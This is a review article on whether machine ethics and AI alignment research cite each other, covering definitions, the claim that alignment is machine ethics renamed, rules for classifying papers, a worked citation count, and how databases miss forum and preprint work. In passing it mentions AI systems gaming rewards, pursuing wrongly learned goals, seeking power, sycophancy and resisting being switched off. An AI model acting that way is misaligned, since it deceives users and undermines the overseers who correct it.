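# Citation patterns between machine ethics and AI alignment

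## The two literatures and the dispute over who cites whom

Machine ethics is research on building or assessing machines that make moral decisions. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals or values that people intend. Researchers in both fields have worked on how a machine could learn what people value, and a common complaint is that they do so without reading each other's work. One of the founders of machine ethics has gone further and described alignment as his own field's subject under a new name. Several alignment researchers, however, describe their problem without involving moral theory. If they are right, it would be unsurprising if the two fields seldom cited each other.

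Machine ethics is much narrower than AI ethics, the study of the moral and social questions that AI raises, such as fairness, accountability and privacy. For example, a study of racial bias in a hiring program belongs to AI ethics but usually not to machine ethics, because nobody built the program to make moral decisions. Alignment is part of AI safety, the wider study of preventing unintended or catastrophic harm from AI.

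### Machine ethics

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Susan Anderson, a pioneer of machine ethics, who wanted machines to choose their actions by "an ideal ethical principle or set of principles". Researchers call a machine that recognises and acts on moral considerations an artificial moral agent.

In an early attempt in 2006, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, on ethical dilemmas with their accepted answers and expected it to judge new ones. The network had trouble when a case needed reclassifying, and Guarini conceded that learning from cases was not enough. Machine ethicists call this approach bottom-up, whereas a top-down system starts from a moral theory. MoralDM, which Dehghani and colleagues described in 2011, weighs consequences unless a choice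 involves a "sacred value", in which case it applies rules of duty. Its builders checked its verdicts against psychological studies of what most people decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes it a model of how people judge rather than how a machine ought to judge.

The name "machine ethics" dates from the first decade of this century. Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist, recalled on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that he and his collaborators were saying "machine morality" when Michael and Susan Anderson took up "machine ethics", which became the usual term. The AAAI, the main professional association for AI research, held a symposium titled "Machine Ethics" in 2005. Wallach and Allen's *Moral machines* (2009) still listed machine morality, roboethics and artificial morality as other names for the field. The review *Reinforcement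 Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) calls machine ethics "not a very large area of research" and adds that its position relative to alignment is not very precise.

### AI alignment

The worry behind alignment is older than either name. Vishwanath and Slavkovik's *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The phrase "value alignment" came into use in the mid-2010s through Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Wallach first heard it at a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico in 2015. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, already attributes the phrase to Russell. In the explanation quoted there, Russell's worry was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A high-quality decision is one that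 scores well on a utility function, which a human designer has to write. A capable machine may do great damage to whatever the designer left out.

Alignment had a forerunner in "friendly AI", the term that Eliezer Yudkowsky coined for the problem of keeping a superintelligent machine benign.

One example is the 2022 work of Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who wanted the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. GPT-3 had been trained only to continue a text. People compared alternative outputs and marked which was better. The team trained a second model to predict those judgements, then adjusted GPT-3 so that its outputs scored well with the second model. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard tool of alignment. Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say that they had aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly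 their labellers and researchers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage as a rare admission.

Guarini's network and OpenAI's model both learn from human verdicts and extend them to new cases. The objection to MoralDM, that matching what people prefer does not make a machine right, applies almost unchanged to GPT-3. But Guarini's examples were moral dilemmas and his network's output was a moral judgement, whereas OpenAI's labellers ranked answers to all kinds of requests. Much of the dispute is about whether the similarity or the difference matters more.

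### The renaming claim and its rival

The clearest statement of the renaming claim found so far comes from a talk rather than a paper arguing for it. In about 2018, Wallach told an audience that he had heard Russell's value alignment as "just another form of machine ethics", which his own community had outlined many years earlier. The Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, published the transcript. In Russell's first version of the idea, machines would learn human values by observing human behaviour. Wallach went up to him straight afterwards and said that it sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine morality. By Wallach's account, Russell "had no idea what I was talking about".

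The description of Russell's proposal as bottom-up seems fair. The story is weak evidence of neglect, because only one party tells it, some years later, and it shows at most that one leading figure in alignment had not come across the other field's vocabulary. Wallach made the broader charge on the podcast in 2019, where he said that the people discussing value alignment in Puerto Rico had "little or no understanding" that machine ethics had ever existed. He and the philosopher James Moor were the only two people there who had been active in machine ethics.

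In the same interview, however, Wallach backed away from much of the renaming claim. When the host, Lucas Perry, suggested that machine ethics and value alignment seemed like different projects, Wallach replied, "They are very different projects." Machine ethicists had asked how to give fairly simple machines some ethical procedure for situations their designers could not foresee. Friendly AI and value alignment researchers had started by assuming a highly intelligent machine and asked how to keep its values in line with human ones. Wallach still maintained that the two were converging, because alignment researchers had begun to run experiments on the limited systems available to them, and these were in effect machine ethics experiments. The premise that the systems are limited is much weaker now that alignment experiments use far more capable models.

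A year later Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor published a chapter, *Moral machines* (2020), with the same title as the 2009 book. They argued that a machine with something like virtue is a better long-term goal for AI safety research than value alignment. This is a weaker position than saying that alignment is machine ethics renamed, because it treats alignment as a competing answer to a shared question.

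Machine ethicists have also classed alignment work as part of their own field without arguing for it. Tolmeijer et al. (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, left "Friendly AI" out of their search terms because, they write in a footnote, it "describes theoretical approaches to machine ethics". They give no argument for this classification. The same footnote credits the term to Roman Yampolskiy instead of Yudkowsky, so both sides make mistakes about the other's literature.

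Colin Allen, Wallach's co-author, has a complaint that is easy to confuse with the renaming claim. It concerns Delphi, a program released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2021 that judged moral situations its users typed in. On a later Carnegie Council podcast, Allen said that Delphi's builders had rejected top-down methods in favor of bottom-up ones and never considered the hybrid he had proposed in a 2000 paper and again with Wallach in 2009. Wallach had asked some of the better-known people in the field whether the team had consulted them, and it had not. If Allen is right, Delphi's builders neglected relevant earlier work. But they were building a machine to make moral judgments, which is machine ethics by anyone's definition, so their omissions are weak evidence about whether the rest of alignment is machine ethics too.

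Those on the other side seldom mention machine ethics, so readers have to infer their view from how they define their own task. In a 2018 proposal for training agents on human feedback, Jan Leike and colleagues called their approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that someone supplies enough feedback. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI were more explicit in 2023, writing "No need to solve human values". They assumed that one could align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe before settling what human values are or how to combine them. On this view, the hard part is getting a very capable system to reliably pursue any intended goal, and moral theory matters for choosing the goal, which can be done later.

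Smart and colleagues, who collected both quotations, think postponing the question is a mistake, because methods become entrenched in the meantime and the preferences of whoever supplied the feedback stay in place by default. This objection applies particularly to Leike's proviso, since even a method that is neutral about ethics needs people to provide feedback, and someone has to choose them. It is weaker against Burns, who limited the claim to avoiding the very worst outcomes.

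Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, separates the two problems differently. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with conflicting moral beliefs could all accept as fair. In 2020 he denied that it is to "identify the true or correct moral theory and then implement it in machines", as Vishwanath and Slavkovik quote him. His approach differs from Anderson's ideal principle, but it is still moral and political philosophy, and a machine ethicist could reasonably claim it as a contribution to the field. So the rival claim is strongest for work like that of Burns and colleagues and much weaker for work like Gabriel's.

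### What citations could show

A cross-citation is a citation from a paper in one literature to a work in the other. For example, the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) cites "Towards machine ethics", which the Andersons and Chris Armen presented at the 2005 symposium. In the opposite direction, Vivek Nallur's 2020 survey of machine ethics systems covers a 2015 paper by Stuart Armstrong on loading values into a machine. *Reading the ethicists*, a blog review of an ethics journal, reports that no other paper in Nallur's table of proposals is on that subject.

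Each position in the dispute implies a different citation pattern. If alignment is machine ethics renamed, an alignment paper on learning values from human judgements has direct predecessors that a well-informed author would cite, and machine ethicists should often cite the newer papers as work on their own problem. If the problems differ, most alignment papers have no reason to cite machine ethics, and citations should be rare in both directions except where the problems overlap, for instance in papers on whose values a system should follow.

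Both sides can expect alignment papers to cite machine ethics rarely. Wallach would attribute this to ignorance, while Burns and colleagues could say they had no use for the material. A low total fits both explanations, and the small size of machine ethics would keep the total down in any case. It is more informative to identify which papers lack the citations and whether they address questions that machine ethicists had already worked on.

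Three kinds of evidence bear on this dispute. Citation counts show how many works from one literature appear in the reference lists of the other. Network maps show which papers cite one another, or which researchers write together, and can reveal separation across thousands of papers at once. Reading the papers to see how they use an idea is slow, but it is the only way to tell whether a paper should have cited work that it left out.

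A search of preprints and the open web in December 2026 found no study that directly measures citations between machine ethics and AI alignment. Among the nearest work, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller decided against using citation data. Digital Science's *Fragmentation of AI research* measures citations between 172 fields from 2014 to 2023, but these fields, such as "Artificial Intelligence" and "Machine Learning", are far too broad to pick out either literature.

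KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, has a classification that groups papers by their citations. One class contains both a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of responses to catastrophic risk from advanced AI and a 2014 paper by Patrick Hew arguing that artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technology. The two subjects were therefore close enough in their citations at that time for an algorithm to group them. But sharing a class does not show that papers on either subject cited papers on the other, and both papers predate nearly all alignment work on language models.

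The evidence from reading papers is also indirect. Smart and colleagues began with 576 papers that cite four influential works on alignment, most of them about training models on human feedback, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with values. They found that 79% of these neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. This supports the suspicion that alignment researchers make little use of moral philosophy, at least in the part of the field that grew out of human feedback. It does not show how often they cite machine ethics, and Burns and colleagues could accept the finding without changing their position.

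The sequel to the blog review, *Reading the ethicists 2*, searches five years of several ethics and philosophy journals for papers relevant to aligning advanced AI. About ten papers per journal per year looked remotely promising, and roughly one every two years survived closer reading. The author dismissed most papers on artificial moral agents as "dull and anthropocentric", but he called Allen's paper from 2000, which he accuses Delphi's builders of overlooking, "surprisingly good". One anecdote cannot replace a count, but it shows that an alignment reader found value in machine ethics when he looked.

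Testing the complaint properly therefore requires measuring citations, and the steps have to be done in order. The first is to set rules for which papers belong to which literature, because a generous definition of either can create or remove the gap. The second is to find the papers, which requires knowing where each group publishes and what the databases miss. One can then count the citations between the two literatures in each direction. These counts have to be compared with a baseline for how many citations would be expected between fields of such different sizes. Cluster and co-authorship maps can then show whether a pattern in a small sample holds more widely. The final step is to address the question that started the dispute, which is whether the missing citations are a sign of reinvention, where someone arrives at an existing answer to the same problem without knowing or crediting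 the earlier work, or whether the two groups were working on different problems.

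## Deciding which papers belong to which literature

In 2005 Allen, Wallach and Iva Smit published "Artificial Morality", a paper on top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. Vishwanath and Slavkovik cite it as machine ethics, but *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) lists it first among research on value alignment. If an alignment researcher cites "Artificial Morality" today, the citation links the two fields only if the paper is classed as machine ethics. Many papers could be classified either way, so the number of cross-citations depends partly on how this is decided.

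### Where researchers put the border

Vishwanath and Slavkovik wrote their paper because people had begun to use the two names interchangeably. They conclude that the fields are "disparate" but intersect in places. Both want ethical AI, they write, but go about it differently:

| | Machine ethics | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Enable machines to make ethical decisions, so that they treat people and other machines well | Keep AI in line with human values, especially shared ones |
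| Basis | Mostly moral philosophy; concentrates on agents, which may work out moral principles from their environment | Often political philosophy, such as overlapping consensus and social choice theory; covers agents and other systems |
| Advantages | The machine can recognise what matters morally in a situation and decide well | Consensus and democratic procedures can guide AI while moral theories remain in dispute |
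| Disadvantages | Nobody agrees on the right moral theory, and existing systems often realise their chosen theory only in part | Including some people's values and not others' can worsen bias; values also change, so systems need constant updating |

They also see a difference in outlook. Some alignment research grew out of the fear that AI will threaten humanity, whereas machine ethicists hope that centuries of moral philosophy can help AI do good. That may be true of the researchers, but it is little help in sorting papers. The table is also little help with the hard cases, which have features from both columns, because "mostly" and "often" describe typical papers.

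A year later, *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) called them "overlapping disciplines" and left open whether the two fields disagree about anything fundamental. It pointed out that a machine aligned with human values would count as an artificial moral agent by machine ethics standards, even though alignment researchers don't see themselves as building one. Slavkovik co-wrote both papers, so even one researcher can draw the border between the fields differently from one paper to the next.

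Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, separates the fields by concept. He calls a system safe to the extent that it avoids harmful malfunctions in its intended uses. A program that terrorists use to attack infrastructure can therefore be safe, if it works as designed, and still be unethical. Alignment is the more general notion of meeting some standard. Specifying a kind of alignment means stating the aim (safety, ethics, the law, what the user intended), whose standards apply, and whether they apply to the outcome or to the way the system reached it. In Baum's example, a man asks an AI assistant to book a restaurant table. If the assistant bribes the staff, he gets the outcome he wanted, but the execution may break moral rules that other people care about.

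On this scheme, machine ethics is the part of alignment that deals with ethical execution, and it tries to build agents that act for the right reasons. Baum contrasts it with "implicit ethical alignment", where a system learns acceptable behaviour from rewards or selected examples. This distinction is clearer than any in the table, but it fits the existing literature awkwardly. Guarini's network learned from labelled cases and did no explicit moral reasoning, so it seems to fall on the implicit side, although machine ethicists regard it as one of their early systems.

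In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) treats alignment as one of the "issues" in machine ethics. He uses "artificial moral agent" to mean any machine whose control or alignment is in question. The term therefore covers even a computer with the millennium bug, and Russell's plan for machines that learn human preferences becomes a plan for one type of artificial moral agent. If a citation study adopted this usage, every alignment paper would also be a machine ethics paper, so there could be no cross-citations to count. Wallach's renaming claim would also be true by definition.

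Other papers treat machine ethics as part of AI alignment. The survey *AI Alignment* treats it as one source of ideas about which values AI should follow. It notes that most alignment research deals with human preferences in general, including those without moral content, while machine ethics deals only with moral values. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes building artificial moral agents as one proposed solution to the value alignment problem, but rejects it because the agents' values might still differ from ours.

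In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) class machine ethics as an area of AI safety, alongside alignment. They sorted safety benchmarks into areas before testing whether the benchmarks measure anything besides a model's general ability. Under alignment they put tests of how well people like a chatbot's answers. Under machine ethics they put ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge; MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games; and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers. Many alignment researchers would consider power-seeking and sycophancy alignment topics. The machine ethics tests also differ in how their scores relate to general ability. Among chat models, ETHICS scores rose with general ability (a correlation of 0.82), while more capable models tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy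 test (−0.50 and −0.67).

### Keywords, labels and reading

Keyword searches are cheap, and for very large collections there is little alternative. Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 conference papers and two lists that they compiled by hand, with 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They give each paper a score:

score = safety terms matched ÷ (safety terms matched + ethics terms matched)

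A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. The ethics list includes "machine ethics", and the safety list includes "value misalignment".

Papers describing the same research can score differently depending on the terms they use. For example, a paper on teaching machines human values scores 0 if the only listed term it uses is "machine ethics", 1 if the only one is "value misalignment", and 0.5 if it uses both. If it uses only "value alignment", which is on neither list, it may not enter the sample.

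*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the ETHICS benchmark, is a real paper much like this one. The formula would classify it as pure ethics, although its title suggests an alignment paper, because "machine ethics" is the only listed term in its title or abstract. That would move its seven authors towards the ethics side of a co-authorship map. The second author, Collin Burns, later wrote that there was no need to solve human values.

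Roytburg and Miller added a second filter, a language model that checked whether each paper was mainly about AI ethics or AI safety. Its instructions place value alignment under safety and do not mention machines that make moral decisions. The pure and mixed labels come from the keywords, so the filter could remove irrelevant papers but could not correct misleading labels. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that a different taxonomy could change their results. These are not serious faults in a study of the wider fields of AI safety and AI ethics, but they mean that its figures do not measure machine ethics against alignment.

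Keyword searches also return papers that do not belong. Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword lists on 225 papers sorted by hand. The lists caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41% and 56%. The catch rates are probably overestimates, because the hand-sorted safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, searched a computational linguistics archive for abstracts with at least two alignment-related words and found 1,089. They removed off-topic clusters, and three annotators then read the remaining titles and abstracts, which reduced the set to 497.

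Missed papers are harder to detect. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. This limits false positives but doesn't measure how many relevant papers the search missed. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found 44 of them only by searching the bibliographies of the others. That is sensible for a review but would be circular in a citation study, because it would select papers using the same citations the study is meant to count.

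A second method is to classify each paper by the label its authors use. This respects how researchers see their own work, but labels change over time. A paper from 2005 could not have called itself value alignment research in Russell's sense, because that usage came later. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) presents machine ethics as a field that grew out of value alignment concerns, although the name "machine ethics" appeared first. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced their benchmark, one sentence of the abstract used both labels, describing progress on machine ethics as a step towards aligned AI. Four years later Hendrycks co-wrote *Safetywashing*, which classifies the same benchmark as machine ethics and contrasts that area with alignment.

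Relying on researchers' own labels raises a more basic problem. Wallach complains that alignment researchers were doing machine ethics without knowing it, and that claim cannot be tested by asking them what they think they are doing.

The remaining method is to read each paper and classify it by the problem it addresses. This is slow, but it can reveal when papers address the same problem under different names. However, the reader's own view of the field affects the results. McKinlay and colleagues included papers that discuss how to get people and autonomous systems to act in aligned ways and that define value alignment at least roughly, whether or not they use the term. Their value alignment literature therefore includes work on artificial virtuous agents. They also describe Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* as one of the earliest reviews on embedding human values in AI. Vishwanath and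 Slavkovik classify both as machine ethics. By McKinlay and colleagues' classification, an alignment paper that cites *Moral Machines* is citing its own field, and much of the supposed gap between the two literatures disappears.

### A counting rule and a worked example

The rule below is for reading. It goes by the main subject of each cited work and ignores what the work calls itself.

- A **machine ethics item** is a cited work whose main subject is building or assessing machines that make moral decisions.
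- An **alignment item** is a cited work whose main subject is making AI pursue intended goals or human values, or the danger if it does not.
- An **item of both kinds** meets both definitions. It gets a separate line and never goes into either of the other counts.

The last rule prevents the common mistake of treating a paper that belongs to both literatures as good evidence that one cites the other. Assigning such a paper to just one literature would hide how hard it is to classify.

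Vishwanath and Slavkovik list 45 references from both fields, which makes their paper a convenient test. The following count is new and small, and a single coder made it using each work's title and the paper's description of it.

| Category | Works |
|---|---|
| Machine ethics items | 28 |
| Alignment items | 8 |
| Items of both kinds | 2 |
| Neither | 7 |

The eight alignment items are Russell's *Human Compatible*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Gabriel's 2020 article, two surveys of alignment, Wiener's 1960 article on automation, and two technical papers. One is about reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The other is about systems that learn a wrong goal in training and pursue it elsewhere. Five of the seven works under "neither" are moral or political philosophy, such as Kant's *Groundwork*.

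Several works could have been classified differently. Wiener was writing about automation in general, but his warning that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies fits the second half of the alignment definition. A 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio and others on managing extreme AI risks went under "neither" because it covers misuse and governance as well as loss of control, and so belongs to AI safety at large. Russell and Norvig's textbook also went under "neither" because its main subject is AI as a whole, although Vishwanath and Slavkovik cite it for Russell's concerns about AI. Gabriel's article went under alignment, but a coder who sees choosing principles for a machine as part of machine ethics would count it as both.

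The two papers that belong to both literatures are Delphi and MACHIAVELLI. Delphi is a model trained to match people's moral judgements, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik give it as an example of work presented as belonging to both fields. MACHIAVELLI tests whether agents behave ethically and whether they seek power, a central worry in alignment.

Four of the machine ethics items could almost be counted with them. Daniel Kasenberg, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz compared ways of training machines ethically, and *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* treats an earlier paper by the same three as a contribution to value alignment. Manel Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors wrote about designing environments in which agents learn to act ethically, then put "moral value alignment" in the title of their next paper on the subject. The other two are a paper on reinforcement learning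 as a framework for ethical decisions and a thesis on ethical benchmarks for language models.

A strict coder who excluded Wiener and classified Gabriel as both kinds would find six alignment items. A generous coder who included Bengio, ignored the rule about separate reporting and counted every doubtful work as alignment would find 15. These coding choices alone would change alignment's share of the reference list from 13% to 33%. Neither figure shows how often machine ethics papers usually cite alignment, because the purpose of this paper was to compare the two fields.

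A second coder can show how far a count depends on one person's judgement. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a second coder went through the same 45 works and marked nine as alignment items, including seven of the first coder's eight. The two would agree on those seven and on the 35 works that neither marked, or 93% of the total. But both said no to most works, so they would often have agreed by chance. The probability of a chance agreement is 8/45 × 9/45 for yes and 37/45 × 36/45 for no, which add up to 0.69. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is then (0.93 − 0.69) ÷ (1 − 0.69), or about 0.78. This is good agreement, but less impressive than 93% sounds.

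A reported kappa is worth checking against the raw rate of agreement. Roytburg and Miller had two annotators judge 120 of their language model's filtering decisions, and they report a Cohen's kappa of .925 with "111 examples" beside it. This looks like the raw rate of agreement, since 111 ÷ 120 is exactly 0.925. With yes-or-no decisions, the true kappa could hardly be above 0.85. The annotators judged only whether papers belonged in the sample, so their agreement does not test the division between safety and ethics.

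A high kappa shows only that two coders applied a rule the same way. Two coders who accepted Arvan's definition could agree on every paper, and they would find no cross-citations.

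## Where each literature is published and what databases miss

A counting rule covers only the papers that a search finds. Machine ethicists mostly publish in journals, edited books and conference proceedings, which the big citation databases cover unevenly. Alignment researchers also put much of their work on preprint servers, laboratory websites and discussion forums, and the databases miss a good deal of it. The data may therefore omit some citations between the two fields.

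### Where machine ethicists publish

AAAI (2005) lists 19 papers from its "Machine Ethics" symposium. One describes a mobile robot that acts on utilitarian principles, and another proposes governing robots with deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, submitted a paper on the ethics and politics of superintelligent machines to the 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics. The organisers rejected it but offered him a poster and a short abstract. In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard blamed poor reviewing. He also complained that every paper on implementation except Guarini's relied on logic, and that the symposium neglected reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. That method later became central to alignment. Hibbard is not a neutral source, but his case shows how peer review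 can prevent a link between the two subjects from forming, which no citation database would record.

No single venue replaced the symposium. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, researchers send their papers to "a wide spectrum of venues". The paper describes an earlier survey that drew on three general AI conferences (AAAI, IJCAI and ECAI) and on AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. Books are also important, including Wallach and Allen's *Moral machines* and the Cambridge University Press collection *Machine Ethics*, edited by Anderson and Anderson.

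The only journal ranking available is a rough one from Juric and colleagues. Under AI ethics, they found 32 articles each in *AI and Society* and *Ethics and Information Technology*, 17 in *Futures* and 16 in *Minds and Machines*. Their query combined "machine ethics" with "AI ethics", "friendly AI" and phrases about existential risk, so the ranking does not show how many of these articles are about machine ethics. The journal an article appears in does not reliably show which literature it belongs to either, since Gabriel's 2020 article on alignment appeared in *Minds and Machines*.

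For a long time, machine learning conferences published little work on ethics. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers for words such as "ethics", "moral", "privacy" and "security". They never found more than about 12 matches per thousand titles at the leading AI and robotics conferences. Interest seemed to be growing at AAAI and IJCAI, but the trend was unclear at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, the main machine learning conferences.

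### Where alignment researchers publish

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, to an older collection of peer-reviewed papers.

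Some alignment papers do appear at ordinary conferences. The 497 that Dönmez and Falenska identified all came from an archive of language-processing papers. But the founders of the Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in 2026, describe the field's research as "scattered across multiple venues". They think traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment, machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities, and workshops don't give authors a formal publication. Online forums are fast, but only the most popular posts get deep expert review. The founders have an interest in promoting their journal, but the trouble Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had in assembling a sample supports the founders' description.

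The Alignment Forum is the best-known of these forums. It opened under its present name in October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page, and replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum.

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to collect all this writing in one dataset. They copied the Forum's posts, except event announcements. For arXiv, the preprint server, they started with a 2020 bibliography and added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading.

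| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv | 707 |
| Wikis | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Reports and articles not on arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

The arXiv papers make up 12% of the total. This figure exaggerates how much of the literature databases miss, because the total includes wiki entries and newsletter summaries, which are not papers. But even among items from just arXiv and the Forum, three quarters are from the Forum.

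Kirchner and colleagues analysed arXiv and the Forum together. Output grew from under 20 items a year to over 400 between 2017 and 2022. A program sorted the items into five clusters by similarity of title and opening text. Mostly applied work, on aligning agents and on aligning tools such as language models, formed two clusters that tended to appear on arXiv, while the clusters on theoretical foundations, governance and value alignment tended to appear on the Forum.

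The value alignment cluster, which deals with understanding human preferences and stopping AI from acting against them, is the closest of the five to machine ethics. A count of cross-citations that used only indexed papers would underrepresent this cluster and overrepresent applied work, where there is probably less reason to cite moral philosophy.

The arXiv figures also show how easily missing papers can create an apparent trend. At first, the number of alignment papers seemed to fall sharply after 2019 while Forum posts kept rising. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite. They ran it on arXiv's AI section and added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number, and the fall disappeared. The classifier scored 0.75 on a measure where 0.5 is chance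 and 1 is perfect, so some of the added papers are probably not about alignment.

The training data included 1,679 arXiv papers that the original 707 cite but that are not about alignment. Any machine ethics preprint on arXiv that the 707 cite should be among them, so the list is a good starting point for a cross-citation count. The list omits all machine ethics works that are not on arXiv, including *Moral machines*.

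### Venues that both fields use

The two literatures have shared meetings since at least 2017. That year, AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop included "Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly", a machine ethics paper judging by its title. "The Off-Switch Game", also presented there, is about whether a machine would let people turn it off, a standard alignment problem. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, whose work is hard to assign to either field, presented "Value Alignment or Misalignment".

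The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) first met in February 2018. Its call for papers listed "Value alignment" directly above "Moral machine decision making". The 2019 *Call for papers* changed the first topic to "Value alignment and AI safety" and kept the second. dblp's *AIES 2018* listing includes an invited talk subtitled "Beyond Value Alignment".

A call for papers shows only what the organisers hoped to receive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined accepted papers, 833 from AIES and 942 from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Most concerned bias, fairness and other social effects of AI, and comparatively few would count as machine ethics. The most striking overlap with AI safety was in learning human values and preferences. Ethics research tended to focus on how to draw out the values of diverse groups, while safety research inferred preferences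 from demonstrations or human feedback.

In the same study, 75% of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics. These figures cover the wider fields of AI ethics and AI safety, and they depend on classifying papers as ethics by venue. An alignment paper at AIES that cites other alignment work could count as an ethics paper that refers to safety, so the fields may be slightly more separate than the figures suggest.

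The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is newer. In a study published in its 2026 proceedings, Roytburg and Miller place it "at the intersection of safety, ethics, and alignment", a description that does not mention machine ethics. One paper about the split between safety and ethics is weak evidence that both sides bring their ordinary research there.

Machine ethics work also appears at conferences where alignment researchers publish. NeurIPS's *AI Meets Moral Philosophy and Moral Psychology* (2023) was a workshop on "computational ethics", another name for machine ethics. The Alignment Journal welcomes "moral philosophy, including metaethics", and one of its advisers, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, co-wrote the book *Moral AI*. But for now the journal is unlikely to review papers on "societal impacts, ethics, and governance of AI", and it rejects benchmark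 papers without review. It might therefore accept a philosophical paper on how a machine should weigh conflicting moral theories, but would reject a test of moral knowledge like ETHICS.

Cross-citations within shared venues should be counted separately, because authors in the same proceedings had an unusually good chance of finding one another's work. If they still seldom cite each other, separate publishing cannot fully explain the scarcity of citations between the two fields.

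### How a citation disappears

In January 2020, Juric and colleagues searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, including AI ethics, AI policy, value alignment and reward hacking. They tuned their queries to a 90% relevance target only on Scopus, then reused them on the other two databases, where relevance may have been lower. Their value alignment query also required the word "ethics", which would exclude many alignment papers and keep those most likely to cite machine ethics.

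Juric and colleagues found the most technical safety articles in *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and *IEEE Access*, with 237. These counts probably reflect the large literature on explaining AI decisions more than work on alignment. They cautioned that much interesting work appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, which made "reinventing more likely".

They did not test that warning, and citation counts alone are not enough to test it. A machine ethicist may miss a blog post and work out the same idea again. Another may read the post and cite it, but the database may miss the citation. The data look the same in both cases, although only the first could be reinvention.

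For a citation to reach the data, the database needs a record of the citing work, its reference list, a record of the cited work and a correct match between the two. Each step can fail:

1. The citing work has no record. If a Forum post cites *Moral machines* and the database does not cover the Forum, the post and all its references are missing. The data would show less alignment writing and fewer citations to machine ethics, with nothing to mark the gap.
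2. The citing work has no reference list. Forum authors often link to a source in the middle of a sentence. Even if a database covered such a post, it would probably show a document with few or no references.
3. The cited work has no record. The reference list of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a 2022 Alignment Forum post with its web address, and a database without the post has nothing to connect this to. Book chapters cause a related problem. If a database has one record for a whole collection, it may credit the book with a citation to a chapter or lose the citation. The book would then look popular and its chapters neglected.
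4. The match fails. Preprints, conference papers and forum versions of the same work can have separate records. The citations are then split between them, so that an influential paper looks like several obscure ones.

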